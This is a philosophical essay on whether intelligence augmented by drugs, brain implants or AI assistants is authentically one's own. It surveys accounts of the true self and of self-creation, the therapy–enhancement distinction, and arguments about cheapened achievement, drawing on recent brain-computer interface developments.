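# Is machine-augmented intelligence one's own? Authenticity objections and the line between therapy and enhancement

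## What is machine-augmented intelligence, and why would anyone call it inauthentic?

Machine-augmented intelligence is human thinking improved by a computing device, which the person may wear, have implanted or use on a screen. Critics ask whether the resulting thoughts, decisions and writing, and the abilities behind them, really belong to the person, and usually express this worry by calling them "inauthentic". Bioethicists have had the same argument about drugs since the 1990s. They usually also debate whether the help is a therapy, which restores or preserves health or normal function, or an enhancement, which improves a person's capacities beyond what health or normal function requires.

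Allen Coin and Veljko Dubljević of North Carolina State University used the term "machine-augmented" in the title of a 2020 paper. In a university press release, *Studies Outline Key Ethical Questions Surrounding Brain-Computer Interface Tech*, Dubljević limited the term to brain-computer interfaces that enhance cognition, and added that none had reached the market. In a broader sense, it also includes a chatbot on a phone.

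### One multiplication, five ways

A shopkeeper, Leila, needs to know what 47 crates cost at 86 dollars each. In her head, she multiplies 47 by 80 to get 3,760 and 47 by 6 to get 282, then adds the two to get 4,042 dollars. The ability that produced that figure is plainly hers.

Another day she is short of sleep, takes a stimulant and goes through the same steps with steadier attention. The method and the arithmetic are still her own, though she might have lost track without the pill, and some people would give it part of the credit. With a calculator, she recognizes that the problem calls for multiplication and enters it correctly, and the chip multiplies. With an AI assistant, she can photograph the invoice and ask what she owes, and the software both chooses the operation and carries it out.

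Nobody has the last device yet, but Coin and Dubljević built their paper around a hypothetical brain-computer interface that augments mathematical ability. Suppose Leila has something like it. She looks at the invoice and 4,042 comes to mind, with no keys and no screen. Whether that ability is hers may depend on the engineering. The implant could pass the numbers to a processor and return the product, which would make it a calculator she operates by thought. Or it could stimulate her brain so that she does sums faster herself, which would make it more like the pill. Leila might not be able to tell which was happening.

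### Assistants and implants in late 2026

An AI assistant is software that answers, advises, drafts or decides at a user's request. Most assistants now run on large language models, which learn from text to predict what comes next and can therefore write. The philosophers Erler and Müller surveyed the field in *AI as IA* (2025), using examples from about 2021: Siri and Alexa, decision-support systems for doctors, and "robo-advisors" for savings. Each did a narrow job. In late 2026, one general assistant can do all of those jobs. It can also draft reports, write and test programs, prove new theorems and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision, though it still makes mistakes.

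A neural interface is any device that records from the nervous system or stimulates it. Examples include cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators, which send current through electrodes in the brain to control conditions such as Parkinson's disease. A brain-computer interface, or BCI, is a neural interface that decodes brain activity and turns it into computer output. Some writers use the term more broadly. Coin calls the cochlear implant a BCI, although it sends signals inward and decodes nothing from the brain. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, use the term both when brain signals drive a machine ("inside out") and when a machine drives activity in the brain ("outside in").

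Brain implants have so far been used for medical purposes. Gordon and Seth report that the communication speed of paralysed people using brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) rose from 15 words a minute in 2021 to 78 in 2023. The 2026 essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* explains that the leading speech implants read from the motor areas of the brain, so they pick up attempts to speak, not private thought. It also describes deep brain stimulators that adjust their current in real time in response to the patient's brain signals.

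Regulators have begun to let companies sell such devices. In March 2026 China approved the NEO implant for people whose arms and legs are paralysed by a spinal cord injury in the neck. According to The Standard's *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device*, it helps them grasp objects using a glove and was the first BCI anywhere approved for commercial use. The evidence for it is still limited. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports 32 cases in the trial. In July the start-up Science Corp got permission to sell a sight-restoring implant in Europe, according to Landymore's *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (2026).

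Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, is at an earlier stage with regulators. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a robot sewed fine electrode threads into Arbaugh's motor cortex in January 2024, letting him move a cursor by thinking where it should go. The company had 12 participants in September 2025, 21 in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when the US Food and Drug Administration let it start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The implant gives its users another way to operate a computer, but Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that it remains investigational and does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

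Companies are planning brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) for healthy people. Bloomberg's *Musk's Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reported that Neuralink hoped to implant a healthy person by 2030. At the time, implant companies were testing only on people sick enough to justify risky brain surgery. In May 2026, Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, was still working to that date, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, raised $252 million from OpenAI and others in January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) expresses hope that BCIs will let "anyone" interact seamlessly with AI. Merge is still in early research and is concentrating on devices that need no surgery, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer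 interface venture*.

Leila's arithmetic implant is much further off than these announcements might suggest. According to Gordon and Seth, the state of the art in 2024 was about 1,000 electrodes, each recording from a few neurons, while the cortex has some 16 billion. They also doubt that anyone will find a single spot where stimulation improves memory, because such processes are not confined to one place in the brain. Healthy people can already wear simpler devices. Erler and Müller describe a BrainCo headband that reads the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and reports pupils' attention levels to their teachers. Schools in China tried it, and critics questioned whether such headsets measure attention reliably.

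### A tool, or a change in the person

Leila's calculator and her stimulant help her in different ways, and Erler and Müller define the difference. They count a technology as human enhancement if it either improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal or gives the person a capability that people do not normally have. A pure therapy does neither. Some treatments are also enhancements, and Erler and Müller call these therapeutic enhancements. A COVID-19 vaccine, for example, protects health by giving the body an immunity that people do not ordinarily have. A brain-computer interface (BCI) restores a paralysed person's ability to use a computer by letting them control it by thought, which people cannot normally do.

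An enhancement in the full sense has to change how the person functions, which a mere tool does not do. Erler and Müller give the example of using a calculator for a complex multiplication. The user gets the right result without doing the mathematics or getting better at it. By this distinction, Leila's calculator is a tool. The stimulant is an enhancement if it raises her concentration above the normal range, but arguably not if it only makes up for a bad night's sleep. The assistant on her phone also seems to be a tool, and Erler and Müller suspect the same is true of most near-term AI that improves people's decisions.

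They did not want to leave such help out of the discussion, so they proposed a wider category, intellectual augmentation. It covers any improvement in decision-making or mental performance beyond the normal, whether or not the person's own functioning changes. It therefore includes every enhancement of the intellect, such as an implant that stimulates the brain to sharpen attention, and also a lot of equipment, such as a headset that beeps when the wearer's mind wanders.

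The standard usage in philosophy is narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2026) defines "enhancement" as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. This excludes training programmes and electronic tools, however much they help. A good part of the older literature on authenticity is therefore about pills, surgery and genes, and anyone who wants to apply its arguments to a chatbot has to show that they still hold.

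Erler and Müller think the distinction affects which objections apply most strongly. Augmentation that leaves the person's functioning unchanged seems to them more open to the charge of inauthenticity, while true enhancement is more likely to raise problems of safety and of freedom from interference with one's own brain. Their major caveat is that some tools may change their users' functioning if the extended mind thesis is right. According to that thesis, an outside object can be a literal part of a person's mind if it is suitably connected to the person's thinking.

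### What "inauthentic" can mean

In its most familiar sense, authenticity means being true to oneself. Critics who use the word this way mean that the augmented person is no longer themselves. Gordon and Seth discuss someone who gets an implant to stop having an addictive personality, and then the harder case in which the implant itself caused the wish to change. Such cases need not involve a success or a skill. What counts as a loss of self depends on whether people discover a self that already exists or create one by living according to values they endorse.

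A different complaint is that the success is not the person's achievement, meaning a success that is valuable partly because it came from the person's own ability or effort. Gordon and Seth distinguish this from inauthenticity and call it the problem of cheapened achievements. They imagine two mathematicians who independently find a new proof, one with the help of a cognition-boosting implant and one without. Both are still themselves, and the dispute is about how much the assisted proof is worth and who deserves the credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses both complaints under authenticity, in separate sections, and notes that critics fear "hollow victories."

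The complaint can also be that the person performs well but the competence is not really theirs. Erler and Müller illustrate this with an AI adviser on moral questions. Its advice might be sound and still leave the user no better at moral reasoning, because it serves up the conclusion "on a plate". A critic can make this objection while accepting that every decision was right.

Leila's five multiplications show how easily one of these can arise without the others. When she uses the calculator to add up an invoice, she is entirely herself and isn't competing with anyone, but it would be strange to call her good at mental arithmetic because of it. If she takes the stimulant before an arithmetic exam, her ability and personality are her own, but another candidate may well object to her mark. A patient whose temperament shifts under brain stimulation may have gained no prize or skill and still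 wonder whether the life they are living is their own.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish the different meanings of authenticity. The NC State release defines it as the extent to which people feel that their abilities and accomplishments are their own. This definition does not separate ability from achievement, and it makes the user's feeling the test. In the abstract of their paper, Coin and Dubljević instead ask how far others can consider the accomplishments authentic or worthy of praise. A student may feel that an essay is wholly hers while her examiner refuses to credit it.

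### From antidepressants to language models

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the line between therapy and enhancement comes from arguments about the limits of health care, where it marked the end of doctors' duty to treat and insurers' duty to pay. Critics of enhancement also needed the line, because almost none of them objected to healing. Bioethicists have proposed several competing ways to draw it.

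In the 1990s, people argued about Prozac. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described patients who became more confident and sociable after treatment than they had ever been. Some felt more like themselves on the drug than off it. These cases raised the question of whether the patients had recovered or acquired new personalities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Carl Elliott's 1998 work, uses the label "psychopharmaceutical Calvinists" for those who distrusted quick chemical fixes for sadness.

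The US President's Council on Bioethics extended the argument well beyond antidepressants in its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003), which also covered children's behaviour, athletic performance and ageing. That year Leon Kass, who chaired the council, published an influential version of the worry about achievement. He argued that study and practice work through words and deeds that the learner can understand, whereas a biomedical enhancement acts on someone who plays no part in the improvement and can only feel its effects. Much of the later writing on "smart drugs", the stimulants that students and professionals take to concentrate, discusses the same worry.

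For a long time, ethicists rarely raised the authenticity objection against implants. Enhancement was already a public goal by 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on faster learning that would go beyond restoring lost function. Yet four years later, Coin and Dubljević found very little in the ethics literature about authenticity and brain-computer interfaces that enhance cognition. They asked why ethicists who doubted that students on smart drugs had earned their test scores did not have the same doubt about people with implants. Part of their answer was that most of the proposed devices were therapeutic, and Coin noted that nobody questions whether a patient's hearing through a cochlear implant is authentic. The rest was that a drug wears off, while people imagine an implant as a lasting change to the mind, or even an extension of it.

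AI assistants entered the debate separately. The philosopher John Danaher wrote about the ethics of handing tasks to them in 2018, when they were Siri and its rivals. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone who used it to write an essay or a job application could face the question of whose work it was, without needing a prescription or surgery. The implant makers are now building on the same technology. OpenAI expects AI in Merge Labs' interfaces to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy brain signals, which would combine software that completes sentences and a device that reads its user's brain in a single product.

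## What does it mean to be true to oneself after a change?

Some of the newly confident patients in Kramer's *Listening to Prozac* asked to stay on the drug after their original symptoms had gone. Kramer reported that they also thought more quickly and had more success at work and in their private lives. DeGrazia (2005) recounts in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity* that some patients came off the drug after several months and then said they had felt fully like themselves only while taking it.

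Kramer thought that patients like these had become "better than well", which would make the drug an enhancement. Erler (2013), in *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, finds this hard to assess. Kramer described some of them as having dysthymia, a chronic form of depression, and someone who has been depressed since early in life has no earlier healthy state to compare with. The drug may simply have brought them to normal for the first time.

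Either way, the remark is puzzling, because the woman claimed as her own a temperament she had never had. Perhaps the depression had hidden a self that was there all along. Or perhaps there was no such self, and she meant that this was the person she wanted to be. Philosophers have based an account of authenticity on each explanation.

### Finding a self and making one

On the true-self account, authenticity means living by a self that is already there to be discovered. The idea goes back to Rousseau and the Romantics, who thought that society leads people away from their own nature. Its best-known modern defender is the philosopher Charles Taylor, who published *The Ethics of Authenticity* in 1991. The account gives a reason to object to enhancement, because if a drug or an implant alters a central trait, the person no longer lives by the self they had, even if the new trait is pleasant.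 The President's Council on Bioethics warned in *Beyond Therapy* that people who use biotechnology to become better, or to like themselves better, risk "turning into someone else". On a strict version of the account, Gordon and Seth write, living authentically would require people to keep their natural form as unaltered as possible, and so to avoid brain-computer interfaces that enhance cognition.

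On the self-creation account, authenticity means shaping oneself by values one reflectively endorses. Sartre, its most famous source, denied that anyone has a nature that settles in advance how they should live, and thought that people who use such a nature as an excuse are in bad faith. On this account, changing oneself is not a betrayal of oneself, but the choice to change may still not be one's own. *True to Oneself?* (Bolt 2007) discusses DeGrazia's example of a woman who wants surgery to look like a Barbie doll. If her wish comes from sexist norms and she does not realize it, the choice is not really hers.

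Carl Elliott, who has written extensively about the authenticity objection, does not fit neatly into either camp. He imagines an accountant in Downers Grove, Illinois, who looks at his lawn mower and his house in the suburbs and wonders whether this is all there is. Elliott worries that if a psychiatrist gave the man Prozac, it might give him a better personality that would still not be his own. Elliott does not believe in a fixed inner essence. As Bolt explains his view, modern Westerners regard their lives as projects for which they are responsible, and think that each person has to look inward to find a way of living that is theirs alone. A pill that made the accountant content might also stop him from searching for his own way of living.

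Kramer's patients had symptoms, whereas the accountant may be seeing his life accurately. Levy, in *Is Authenticity Coherent?*, takes Elliott to be arguing that any enhancement that reconciled the man to this life would leave him worse off than if he were unhappy. Levy also asks why the suburban accountant is the most common example of inauthenticity. The question is fair, because the example persuades only readers who already think that a commute, a mid-range car and a lawn make a poor life, but another accountant might love all three and be entirely himself.

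### DeGrazia's case for chosen change

David DeGrazia, a philosopher at George Washington University, thinks that much of the worry comes from the two meanings of the word "identity". Numerical identity means remaining one and the same thing over time, as a car does when some of its parts are replaced. Narrative identity is a person's conception of who they are, including their central values, the people and roles they identify with, and the story they would tell of their life. An adolescent who asks "Who am I?" is asking about narrative identity.

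Critics of enhancement reason that it alters a person's identity, that altering a person's identity is highly problematic, and that enhancement is therefore highly problematic. DeGrazia answers in steps:

1. Enhancement leaves numerical identity intact. If a person is a living organism, the same organism is still there afterwards. If a person is a continuing mental life, that continues too, because the person remembers life before the change and keeps most of their intentions and attitudes.
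2. Enhancement can alter narrative identity, but so can getting fit or becoming good at something one values.
3. A change of numerical identity would be a disaster, because the original person would have ceased to exist. Nothing so drastic happens when people come to see themselves differently. The critics' argument looks valid only because "identity" changes its meaning between the two premises.
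4. A person who is willing and lucky enough to shape their own character is the first author of their life story as well as its main character. A change they choose for themselves can therefore be an authentic part of that story.

DeGrazia requires the choice to be autonomous and honest. People act autonomously when they act on a preference they identify with, and when that identification does not come mainly from influences they would find alienating on careful reflection. Kramer's patients seem to qualify if they thought about what the drug was doing to them and still wanted it.

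A critic might reply that some traits are so central that nobody should change them, even by choice. Elliott writes that changes such as making someone smarter "cut much closer to the bone" than other improvements. DeGrazia considers seven candidates for such a core, from personality and the need for sleep to gender and membership of the human species, and finds none that enhancement is likely to violate. He points out that nobody objects when parents send children to preschool to sharpen their minds or when retired people do crosswords to keep theirs sharp. Genes produce intelligence only together with an environment, and they mutate throughout life, so we cannot distinguish these activities from enhancement by saying that they only bring out the potential in a person's original genes. If a lucky mutation made DeGrazia much cleverer, his new level of intelligence would surely count as his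 own, and he sees no reason to treat a deliberate change differently.

He allows for one possible exception. It may be wrong to change a core trait for a frivolous reason, for example by having brain surgery to become less intelligent because it would be funny. He suspects that this would show too little self-respect, but does not pursue the idea.

### When a chosen change can still be a betrayal

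Bolt, a Dutch medical ethicist, thinks that DeGrazia has not answered the critics' main concern. As the philosopher Marya Schechtman argues, people care about identity because it underlies responsibility for past actions, concern for one's own future, fair compensation for sacrifices, and survival as oneself, not just because they want the same organism to be around next year. All of these seem to depend on what a person is like, and so on narrative identity. Schechtman thinks people can be more or less alive in this sense, so she even takes at face value a report that one of Kramer's patients "had not been alive" before taking an antidepressant. DeGrazia could accept all this and still ask what is wrong with a change that the patient wanted.

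Bolt's other argument is harder to answer. In his book on identity, DeGrazia imagines a man called Chiang, whom a political party has brainwashed into burning books and torturing intellectuals. Chiang knows what the party did to him and is grateful for it. DeGrazia concludes that Chiang's desire to burn books is now autonomous. But the brainwashing also produced the gratitude, so Chiang's approval is poor evidence that the new values are his own. Enhancement could raise the same difficulty even when nobody intends to manipulate the person. *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* discusses a woman called Kelly, who acquires a new self through neuroenhancement and then accepts it. Her acceptance can't settle whether the new self is her own, because we would first have to know whether the acceptance is her own.

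To deal with cases like Chiang's, Bolt borrows a condition from the philosopher Insoo Hyun. A person's values are inauthentic if others compelled the person to hold them by illegitimately closing off reasonable alternatives open to people with similar abilities. This is still a fairly narrow sense of authenticity, because it concerns only how someone came by their values. In Bolt's broad sense, authenticity is an ideal of self-fulfilment. Bolt illustrates it with a pill, imagined by the bioethicist Erik Parens, that produces a feeling of intimacy where there is none. People could take the pill freely, with every alternative open to them, and still not be living authentically in this sense. Bolt wants public debate to include the broad ideal, but admits that fixed ideas of real happiness have a history of undermining individual freedom.

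In *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?* (2010), Alexandre Erler defends an account of the true self that needs no hidden essence. On his account, the true self consists of the central features of a person's narrative identity, the ones that significantly shape their life. These features can change, and the person need not approve of them. Erler's example is Oscar, a gay man who spends ten years trying to rid himself of his attraction to men. On DeGrazia's view, the attraction is not part of Oscar's identity, because he rejects it. Erler finds this implausible, because the attraction has shaped so much of Oscar's life. On Erler's account, a drug that removed it would change Oscar's true self.

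Such a change is not automatically inauthentic. Erler counts people as inauthentic only if they fail to be true to themselves when doing so would have been valuable. Elisabeth, for instance, was bullied and excluded in high school. She now has a good career and a happy family, but she resents her old classmates, who have never apologized, and stays away from reunions. Her friend Sonya was treated much the same way but bears no grudge, because bad things "roll off her back". Elisabeth envies her and takes a drug that blunts the emotional force of the memories. She then gets in touch with her classmates, forgives them even though they have not apologized, and feels better for it.

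DeGrazia has little to object to here, since Elisabeth chose the change and is glad of it. Erler still thinks she has betrayed herself, because she deliberately interfered with her disposition to resent real wrongs, which she had good reason to resent. Memory editing can also make a life inauthentic by making it less truthful, as it would if Lady Macbeth erased her memory of her part in Duncan's murder. The verdict on Elisabeth is more open to dispute because it depends on whether her resentment was worth keeping. Someone who admires forgiveness may think the drug helped her towards something better.

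Neil Levy has tried to answer the authenticity objection without choosing between the two accounts. According to Kadlac's *The Challenge of Authenticity* (2018), Levy argued that neither entirely rules out legitimate enhancement. His central comparison is with transgender people who seek surgery. On a true-self account, surgery can bring a woman's body into line with who she already was. On a self-creation account, it can carry out her decision about who to be. A drug that changes someone's mood could serve either purpose, and Kramer's patients could describe their treatment in either way. This defeats the claim that enhancement is always inauthentic, but it does not settle individual cases. The two accounts still lead to different conclusions in Elisabeth's case.

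### Accounts that combine the two

Levy has also pointed out that a person with lasting talents and dispositions can still change, though not into just anyone. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, call this the dual-basis framework and build an account on it. They want to avoid a problem that Erler and the psychiatrist Tony Hope found in accounts based on endorsement. If a woman is trying to work out which of her desires are authentic, it doesn't help to tell her that they are the ones she endorses after careful reflection, because she wants to know whether the reflection itself is authentic.

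Pugh and colleagues reply that she should look at how her values fit together and how she came to have them. They take the true self to consist of a person's values and rational beliefs that are compatible with one another. Such values tend to last because other values support them. They can still change radically, as long as the person can understand the change in terms of something they already cared about. In *A Christmas Carol*, the ghosts persuade Scrooge to stop being a miser by showing him that he will die alone and despised. This works because he already didn't want to die that way. Pugh and colleagues compare authentic change to rebuilding a raft at sea, where the sailors can replace any plank but have to stand on the others while they do it.

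Chiang probably fails this test, since brainwashing gives him no reason that his earlier self could recognize. More surprisingly, a patient with long-standing anorexia may hold her wish to be thin authentically if she has built a coherent set of values around it over the years. Pugh and colleagues also distinguish traits from values. If brain stimulation gives a patient urges that he dislikes, the urges are inauthentic, but he can still decide whether the treatment is worth it. They worry more about stimulation that makes a patient apathetic, because it may damage the concerns he would use to judge the treatment.

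A drug that lifts someone's mood without changing their feelings of worthlessness may leave them alienated from their own cheerfulness. But Pugh and colleagues accept that a patient can find even a directly induced change intelligible if she wanted it beforehand. This is a large concession, because Elisabeth also wanted her change beforehand, so it would probably count as authentic too. In practice, their account may allow nearly as much as DeGrazia's. They admit that it also gives no easy answer about someone who moves back and forth between two coherent sets of values.

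Bublitz and Merkel (2009), in *Autonomy and Authenticity of Enhanced Personality Traits*, point out that most contemporary accounts of autonomy rest on some notion of authenticity. If they are right, authenticity matters beyond how people feel about themselves, because an enhancement that left them with inauthentic traits could also cast doubt on the autonomy of their later decisions. Where autonomy depends on endorsement, the suspect traits would be those that people do not endorse, whether or not they came from a drug.

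The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger puts more weight on the story people tell about themselves. On this view, an authentic person has an accurate and coherent story that portrays somebody in particular. If an enhancement suddenly made a shy man outgoing, his story might lose its coherence at first, then regain it when he connected the change with his long-standing wish to be less shy. He would be inauthentic if he could not make sense of the change, or if he told himself a false story about it. *Memory Modification and Authenticity* (Leuenberger, 2022) combines this view with a dual-basis view, which looks at the process of change, and concludes that the effect of a memory technology depends crucially on how it works. In a 2026 paper, Leuenberger argues that authenticity matters because people own their authentic actions more fully than others, and the more fully they own a meaningful action,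 the more meaning it adds to their lives.

Adam Kadlac of Wake Forest University defines authenticity as presenting oneself to others as one is, rather than as having the right kind of inner self. He starts from Holden Caulfield, the narrator of *The Catcher in the Rye*, who complains that nearly everyone is a phony. On Kadlac's view, a student who takes the stimulant Adderall to write a paper is inauthentic if he denies it but not if he openly admits it, even if he broke a rule. Sincerity is not enough, because people can be wrong about themselves. A man who sincerely but wrongly believes he is good at basketball presents himself falsely.

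On Kadlac's account, people have to disclose only what others can reasonably expect to know. An athlete's rivals expect him to follow the rules, so secret doping is phony. A stranger at a party has no claim to know whether the woman he is talking to takes medication for anxiety, and Kadlac thinks she may even lie if he asks. Elisabeth and Kramer's patients therefore need not be inauthentic unless they hide their treatment from someone who should know about it. Because this test looks at what people hide from others, it is easier to apply than the other tests, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know for herself whether her new temperament is her own.

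### Why people see the good in the true self

Many of these arguments rely on the reader's sense of who somebody really is. Pugh and colleagues summarize a psychology review by George Newman and others, who found that people emphasize good features, especially morally good ones, when they assess a true self, whether their own or somebody else's. People also tend to think of those features as biologically based, unchanging and deep inside the person. *Authenticity is more than self-enhancement* cites related findings that people consider their positive behaviour more authentic than their negative behaviour, and that they regard their socially desirable behaviour as authentic whether or not it fits their picture of themselves.

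It seems natural to say, for example, that the ghosts helped Scrooge find his real self. Suppose instead that three ghosts talk a generous man into hoarding his money by appealing to a fear of poverty he has always had. If the research is right, most people would say he had lost himself. Yet he has changed as much as Scrooge did, and he understands the reasons for his change just as well.

An intuition about authenticity may therefore be partly a judgement about what is good. Somebody who admires confidence will tend to say that Prozac revealed Kramer's patients, while somebody who distrusts easy contentment will tend to say that it would replace the accountant. Neither reaction is much use as evidence until the person can defend the value behind it. Erler tries to guard against this bias by distinguishing the true self from the ideal self. In Erler's view, an irascible man who learns to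 stay calm has improved his true self rather than uncovered a calm one. But Erler also asks whether staying the same would have been valuable, which again requires a moral judgement.

The research does not prove that there is no true self. Pugh and colleagues note that a person's true self might be bad even if people rarely see it that way, but are more concerned about who decides which values are authentic. If a doctor is unsure which of a patient's conflicting values are authentic and picks the ones most people share, the doctor may override the patient in the name of the patient's true self.

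If people look for the true self mainly in moral character, they may be less troubled by a change in someone's memory than by a change in their kindness. This would fit the debate so far, in which the most persuasive examples have been about moods, grudges and guilt.

### One better memory, judged by each account

Erler gives an example that connects intelligence with character. Solomon, a journalist who is always looking for ways to be more effective, starts taking a memory-enhancing drug and is very pleased with how accurately he remembers things. But he can no longer forget any personal failure, however minor, and each one keeps coming back as vividly as before. He used to have high self-esteem, but now he has feelings of low self-worth that seem completely alien to him. Although this annoys him, he keeps taking the drug.

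Erler thinks that Solomon's life is now inauthentic to some degree, and that rival accounts imply the same. The table applies the accounts to him, and then to a hypothetical Solomon who gets the better memory without the self-doubt.

| Account | Better memory with self-doubt | Better memory alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strict true-self account | Inauthentic: both his memory and his temperament have left their natural state | Still inauthentic, if his natural memory is part of his true self |
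| DeGrazia | He may have chosen the drug autonomously, but he does not identify with the self-doubt | Authentic, if the choice is autonomous and honest |
| Erler | Inauthentic to some degree, because of a side effect | No serious concern |
| Bolt | In the narrow sense, depends on whether he had a reasonable alternative to the drug | The same |
| Pugh and colleagues | The self-doubt is an inauthentic trait, but he can still weigh it against the benefits | Authentic, if it serves values he already held |
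| Leuenberger | Depends on whether he can fit the self-doubt into an accurate story of his life | Probably authentic, and may help him tell the story accurately |
| Kadlac | Authentic, unless he misleads people who can expect to know | The same |

Once the self-doubt is gone, only the strict true-self account gives a reason to object to the better memory as such. Anyone who holds that account has to explain why crosswords are acceptable, and DeGrazia's points about genes and environment make this difficult. The other accounts give a reason to object to the luckier Solomon's choice only if something is wrong with the way he chose the drug or with what he tells people about it. Those accounts were designed for changes in what a person feels, values and wants, whereas a better memory need not change what Solomon wants and helps him to get it.

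However, character and memory are not completely separate. Erler treats Solomon's self-doubt as a contingent side effect of the drug, but it may be hard to avoid in practice. Someone who remembers everything better will also remember humiliations better, and a perfect memory might make even Sonya resentful. An external record avoids this problem. If an AI assistant transcribes Solomon's interviews and finds him a quotation when he asks for it, his memories of old failures stay as faint as they were. He then has every reason to feel like himself, though it is much less clear that he has a better memory.

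Kadlac describes a case that raises doubts about a person's ability but not her character. A candidate for an academic job gives her trial lecture on a drug that she won't be able to take once she has the post. Nobody has asked her about medication, and she has told no lies, but her audience wrongly assumes that she can teach like this every week. Kadlac thinks they might reasonably regard the lecture as somewhat phony. They would be wrong about what she can do even if her temperament and values were the same on the drug as off it.

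## Does help from a drug or a machine cheapen an achievement?

Suppose the job candidate in Kadlac's example had told her audience about the drug before her lecture. Nobody would have had a false impression of her, but some might still have thought less of the lecture. They would be objecting that the drug made it less of an achievement, even if it didn't affect her honesty or character.

Two well-known arguments for this view date from when the President's Council on Bioethics was preparing *Beyond Therapy*. The council's chairman, Kass (2003), argued in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* that biomedical aids work on a passive subject. The political philosopher Michael Sandel argued in a paper for the council that they take credit away from the person who uses them. Later writers often merge the two arguments. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, for instance, gives a template in which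 enhancement undermines "effort and ability" together. The arguments are easier to assess separately, because some replies work against only one of them.

### The passive subject and the pharmacist

Kass starts from the way people ordinarily improve. Someone who wants to be braver can face frightening things and see why this should help, whereas a pill that removed fear would teach them nothing about courage. His argument goes roughly like this:

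1. A success is a person's own achievement to the extent that it comes from their knowing and willing activity, in which they can see how their efforts lead to the result.
2. A drug or an implant acts directly on the body and brain. The person plays no part in the change, feels its effects without understanding them, and can skip the effort that the improvement used to require.
3. To the extent that a success comes from such an aid, it is therefore not truly the person's achievement.

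Kass thinks that the merit of hard work matters, but calls it "not the deepest basis" of the objection. He cares more about whether people are aware of what they are doing and why it works. He therefore does not object to a drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand or keeps a pianist's palms dry, because the drug is not the source of the excellent performance. He also has little objection to coffee or Ritalin if it lets a tired student learn with their own powers. He is stricter when a device supplies the result. In his view, using a calculator does not mean he knows arithmetic, and he doubts that he would know physics if a chip downloaded a physics textbook into his brain.

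Sandel (2002), in *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, is concerned with whom we should admire:

1. People deserve admiration for a success in proportion to the part they played in it as agents.
2. The more an enhancement contributes to a performance, the smaller the person's own part becomes.
3. As the enhancement contributes more, admiration should therefore move from the person to whoever supplied or designed it.

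Sandel thinks that if a baseball player hits 70 home runs on steroids, our admiration shifts "from the player to his pharmacist". He imagines a batter with implanted computer chips that perfect the angle and timing of every swing. This batter would hit a home run off every pitch in the strike zone, and the home runs would be his inventor's achievements.

Sandel thinks this argument has considerable merit but does not identify the main problem with enhancement, which he takes to be a drive to master nature instead of appreciating what it gives us. He also notes that fans admire both Pete Rose, who succeeded through grit, and Joe DiMaggio, who made baseball look effortless. If DiMaggio deserves that admiration, we have some reason to doubt that enhancement cheapens success by reducing the effort involved.

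### Effort and ability

Whether DiMaggio's ease matters depends on what makes an achievement valuable. The philosopher Gwen Bradford, who developed the leading difficulty-based account, explains in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that an achievement is a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product itself may be worthless. Being on top of Mount Everest has no value in itself, but the first ascent was a great achievement, and a helicopter ride to the summit would hardly be one. Difficulty also depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, though not for most people.

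The process has to be competent because a person can struggle towards a goal in complete confusion and reach it by accident. Competence here means roughly "knowing what he's doing", according to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Luck can still play a part, as it did in the development of penicillin.

Bradford uses perfectionism to explain why difficulty can make something better, even though people usually try to avoid it. Perfectionism, which has roots in Aristotle, holds that it is good to exercise characteristically human capacities. She counts the will as one of these capacities. Difficult activities exercise it extensively, while competence exercises reason. Many people seem to value difficulty in their hobbies. For example, they bake bread although they could easily buy better. But Bradford doesn't recommend washing clothes by hand, because most people have more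 valuable achievements to pursue.

Other philosophers put ability first. John Greco and Ernest Sosa hold that knowledge is a kind of achievement, in which a person reaches the truth through their own cognitive ability. Bradford thinks this is circular, because achievement requires competence and competence is a form of knowledge. Even if she is right, we can still use ability to assess successes other than knowledge. Gordon (2024), in *Human Enhancement and Augmented Reality*, cites Joel Feinberg's view that people deserve credit for an outcome to the extent that their character or abilities caused it. Gordon connects this view with Sandel's argument, and Bradford's with Kass's remarks about effort.

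The two accounts can differ on the value of the same aided success. Suppose a strong chess player takes a drug that relieves the strain of concentrating. She finds the winning plan she would have found without it, but with half the exertion. Her win is worth as much as before if its value comes from her ability, but less if its value comes from difficulty. Now suppose a different drug leaves the game just as exhausting but lets her see further ahead than she ever could. She exercises her will as much as before, so Bradford's account gives little reason to discount the win. On an ability-based account, we would have to decide whether the new foresight counts as her ability or the drug's contribution.

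*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that Bradford's account focuses too narrowly on the will. As a compromise, it proposes that an achievement can fully exercise any of a range of valuable human capacities. Under this proposal, both the relaxed chess player and DiMaggio would keep their achievements.

### Choosing the aid, and using it

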